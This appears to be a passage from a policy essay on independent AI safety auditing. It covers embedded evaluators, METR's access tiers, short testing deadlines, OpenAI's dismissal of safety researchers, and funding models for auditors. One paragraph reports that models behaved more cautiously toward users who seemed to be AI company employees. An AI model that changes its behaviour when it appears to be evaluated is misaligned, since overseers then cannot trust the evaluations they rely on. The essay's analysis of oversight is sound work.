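Anthropic's first partner was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that each firm expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluations, and acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic is paying for Accenture's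 work directly but believes that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

Accenture also has a commercial reason to want Anthropic to succeed. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group to help companies adopt Claude, with training for about 30,000 Accenture staff. On the day of the evaluation deal, more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter asking that embedded evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess, a condition Accenture would struggle to meet. KPBS's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that the two companies' press releases did not address the potential conflict.

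METR does not take payment from AI companies or their staff, and said it received none for its report on the Hugging Face attack. But it disclosed that working with unreleased models and using AI products without paying for all the computing power gave it an incentive to maintain "a cordial relationship with AI companies". It works from a research centre that hosts some of these companies' staff, and some people on the project had close personal relationships with AI company staff. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

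These disclosures show why an unpaid evaluator isn't necessarily independent. If it loses access to a leading developer, it may lose much of its ability to do its work, even if it loses no income. The disclosures don't show that METR softened anything, and its published disagreements with Anthropic suggest that it is willing to criticise a company it depends on for access.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, but they can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Withholding the architecture could matter for safety, because a model's design can affect how easily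 anyone can follow its reasoning.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, with different rights to publish.

| Tier | What the evaluator can examine | What the evaluator can publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | A narrow question | Findings that Anthropic approves |
| Second | More internal information | Findings without approval, apart from redactions that the evaluator can publicly challenge |
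| Third | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams can see | Much the same as in the second tier |

METR is in the third tier. SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluates biological risks, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. A favourable report from the first tier deserves less weight than the same report from the third, partly because readers can't know whether Anthropic would have approved an unfavourable one.

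METR's terms are a real improvement on the earlier arrangement, which let Anthropic veto a whole review. But a developer with a right to redact can still remove a lot, as happened with METR's October assessment of the pace of Anthropic's research.

### Too little time, or too much company

A developer can also limit an audit by giving the auditor little time. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test GPT-6 Astra before its release, and SecureBio reduced the scope of its work to fit. According to SecureBio's disclosure, which KPBS quotes, it got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, advises that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

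A short deadline tends to favour the developer on tests of dangerous abilities, because those abilities can take skill and repeated attempts to draw out. The four-day deadline would hardly weaken a finding of serious danger by SecureBio. But if SecureBio had found none, a regulator should ask what SecureBio would have tried with another 16 days.

Embedding evaluators in a company gives them more time but creates a different risk. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo warns that auditors who have a desk at the company and go for drinks with its staff will find it harder to criticise people who have almost become friends. He also argues that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents can be as useless as none. Auditors therefore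 need to talk to the same people whose friendship may bias them. Rotating auditors between developers could limit these friendships, but each new team would have to learn how the company works.

Embedded evaluators may also see slightly different behaviour from what the public sees. Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, found in August 2026 that models changed their behaviour depending on who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but the models answered AI company employees more cautiously. An evaluator working on company hardware could look like an employee to the model, so it would be sensible to repeat some tests from an ordinary customer account.

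### The dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors also need a developer's staff to be willing to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on the case.

KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) gives both sides' accounts of the firings. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing the company's intellectual property. Korbak wrote that OpenAI blamed the way he had communicated with METR but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. Wang wrote that OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed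 this access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it. All three believed the stated reasons were pretexts.

OpenAI denied this. It said the three had broken its policies on sensitive information more than once, and that their conduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a statement on 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said its investigation had found a serious breach that the researchers had not described in their public letter. It said it does not dismiss anyone for raising concerns. It also said it agreed with the letter's call for AI companies to keep their models' reasoning open to monitoring, and that it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

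The public evidence does not establish who is right. All four accounts come from interested parties, and thezvi points out in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI did not say whether it had told the researchers what the further breach was. The company may have good reasons to keep personnel matters private, but this privacy makes its claim very hard for outsiders to contradict. A regulator with the power to demand documents could compare the investigation file with the rules OpenAI had given its staff.

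Even if OpenAI was justified, its remaining staff may be more guarded with outside evaluators. An auditor who hears no concerns in interviews should therefore be less reassured than before. METR has proposed that developers allow private staff interviews. These interviews would help more if employees also had written rules on what they could share and a way to report pressure to someone outside the company.

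### Licensed verifiers

Illinois and California have passed laws that give private auditors a role in checking developers. Supporters of licensing want private verifiers to compete to check whether developers meet government-set goals. They argue that specialists can update their methods faster than legislators can update a law.

A licence can exclude incompetent auditors, but it doesn't stop a developer choosing the most lenient competent one. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers under the leading proposals. Scholl's *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* compares such verifiers to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. The government had certified the agencies, but banks paid them to rate packages of loans. If an agency refused to give a package the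 top rating, the bank could go to a competitor. The penalties for generous ratings came years later and were never large enough to threaten the agencies' survival.

The same incentives could easily apply to AI. Suppose an audit client is worth $1 million a year in profit and will stay for five years if the auditor is lenient. The auditor thinks it has a 10% chance of being caught and fined. Scholl reports that the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX were fined $745,000. With a fine of that size, the expected penalty is $74,500, against a gain of $5 million. The fine would have to exceed $50 million to make leniency unprofitable, unless the auditor also risked losing its licence or its other clients.

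### Pooled funds and assigned auditors

With a pooled fund, developers no longer choose or directly pay their own assessors. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests that leading companies each contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, which it estimates at $10 million to $50 million per company. The fund would select and pay the assessors and rotate them after a set period.

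They proposed that an industry body launch the fund, which would make it quicker to set up. But if contributions are voluntary, the companies could cut the budget after a run of unwelcome findings. Kalkar and colleagues instead want a law to make payment compulsory. A separate administrator would invite verifiers to submit plans, compare the plans on quality before price, and choose among those that qualified. A developer could object to a verifier's documented conflict of interest or lack of qualifications, but could not pick a replacement. Verifiers would earn their fees by completing agreed stages of the work, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more failures.

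The plan also includes a reserve to pay for repeat assessments, and neither the companies nor the original verifier could block these repeats. Together with central payment and assignment, this comes close to what worked in Gujarat. But many of the bodies the plan needs don't exist yet, and several of the people who designed it work for organisations that evaluate AI, a field that would gain from compulsory funding.

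Alternatively, a regulator could assign the auditor itself and bill the developer. Similarly, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order an expert review of a financial firm at the firm's expense, and either the authority or the firm appoints the reviewer. A regulator with legal powers can also demand access for the auditor, which a fund can't do without legal backing. However, the regulator may come under political pressure to choose a lenient auditor.

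Scholl objects that random assignment destroys competition, because verifiers who get work whatever they do have less reason to develop better tests. Kalkar and colleagues answer this by favouring verifiers whose past work did well in quality reviews, which would reward accuracy instead of leniency. That seems better than choosing verifiers purely at random or letting the developer choose, provided the reviewers can recognise good work.

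Assigning auditors to developers also can't create more qualified auditors. The field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide, and many evaluators share friends, employers and beliefs about AI risk with developers' staff. An auditor that doesn't depend on any company may still miss a danger because it thinks about the problem the same way the developer does.

### Insurers who bear the loss

LawAI would require developers to buy liability insurance because an insurer that covers an unsafe model has to pay for the damage, unlike an auditor that only issues a certificate. The insurer could charge careful developers less and refuse to cover reckless ones.

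This works best for harms that are frequent enough for insurers to price and small enough for them to cover. Koivula and Tlaie warn that AI risks may be systemic and global, which makes them much harder to insure than car accidents. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, and the policy pays at most $1 billion. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the insurer expects to pay only $1 million. An inspection that cost $5 million and halved the risk would prevent $50 million of expected harm but save the insurer only $500,000, so the insurer wouldn't pay for it.

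| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who bears the cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed verifiers hired by developers | The developer | The developer | Developers can shop for leniency |
| Pooled fund | The fund's administrator | Developers jointly | Voluntary contributors can withdraw, and few auditors qualify |
| Assignment by a regulator | The regulator | The developer | Political pressure on the regulator |
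| Compulsory insurance | The insurer | The developer, through premiums | The insurer ignores losses above the policy limit |

A regulator could combine these arrangements. Insurance might cover ordinary harms such as data breaches, while assigned auditors examine the catastrophic risks that no insurer could pay for. None of the arrangements guarantees the auditor enough access or time, so the law would have to set those separately.

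### Weighing an auditor's report

A regulator should ask an auditor the same questions about interest, access and omissions that it asks a developer. It needs to know who chose and paid the auditor, what other business the auditor has with the developer, and whether the developer approached anyone else first. It should also find out what the auditor asked to see, what the developer refused, how long the work took, and which findings the developer removed or had the right to remove.

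An auditor's dependence on the developer should affect how readers weigh some parts of its report more than others. An auditor with a commercial tie can still supply raw logs that anyone with access can check. Its opinion that the company has a strong safety culture would need much more support. An unfavourable finding from an auditor that depends on the developer's goodwill is usually more persuasive than a favourable one, though evaluators may gain funding or influence when the public is worried about AI.

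The regulator should also separate what the auditor found from what the company told the auditor. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* makes this easy by summarising Anthropic's case in one section and assessing it in another. Anthropic had argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research, but METR did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported that conclusion. A reader who saw only the summary of Anthropic's case could easily mistake it for METR's view.

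A regulator who confuses an independent test with a restated result can count the same evidence twice. In the running example, a second, independent pass lowers the chance that a model is unsafe from 2.6% to about 0.3%, but an auditor that restates the developer's result leaves it at 2.6%. Either auditor might write "the model passed", so the regulator has to find out who ran the test.

OpenAI's assurance that the Hugging Face transcripts were unredacted has some support, because METR saw no sign of redaction. It deserves more weight than an unsupported assurance but less than METR's own estimate of how complete the set of transcripts was.

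Even a good audit may change little if nobody has to respond to it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, covers 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026. For 154 (86%) of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, the company had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate response linked to the finding. Companies may have fixed some of these problems without announcing it, but outsiders can't credit them with repairs they don't know about. A regulator could set a deadline for the developer to answer each serious finding and then pay the auditor to check the repair.
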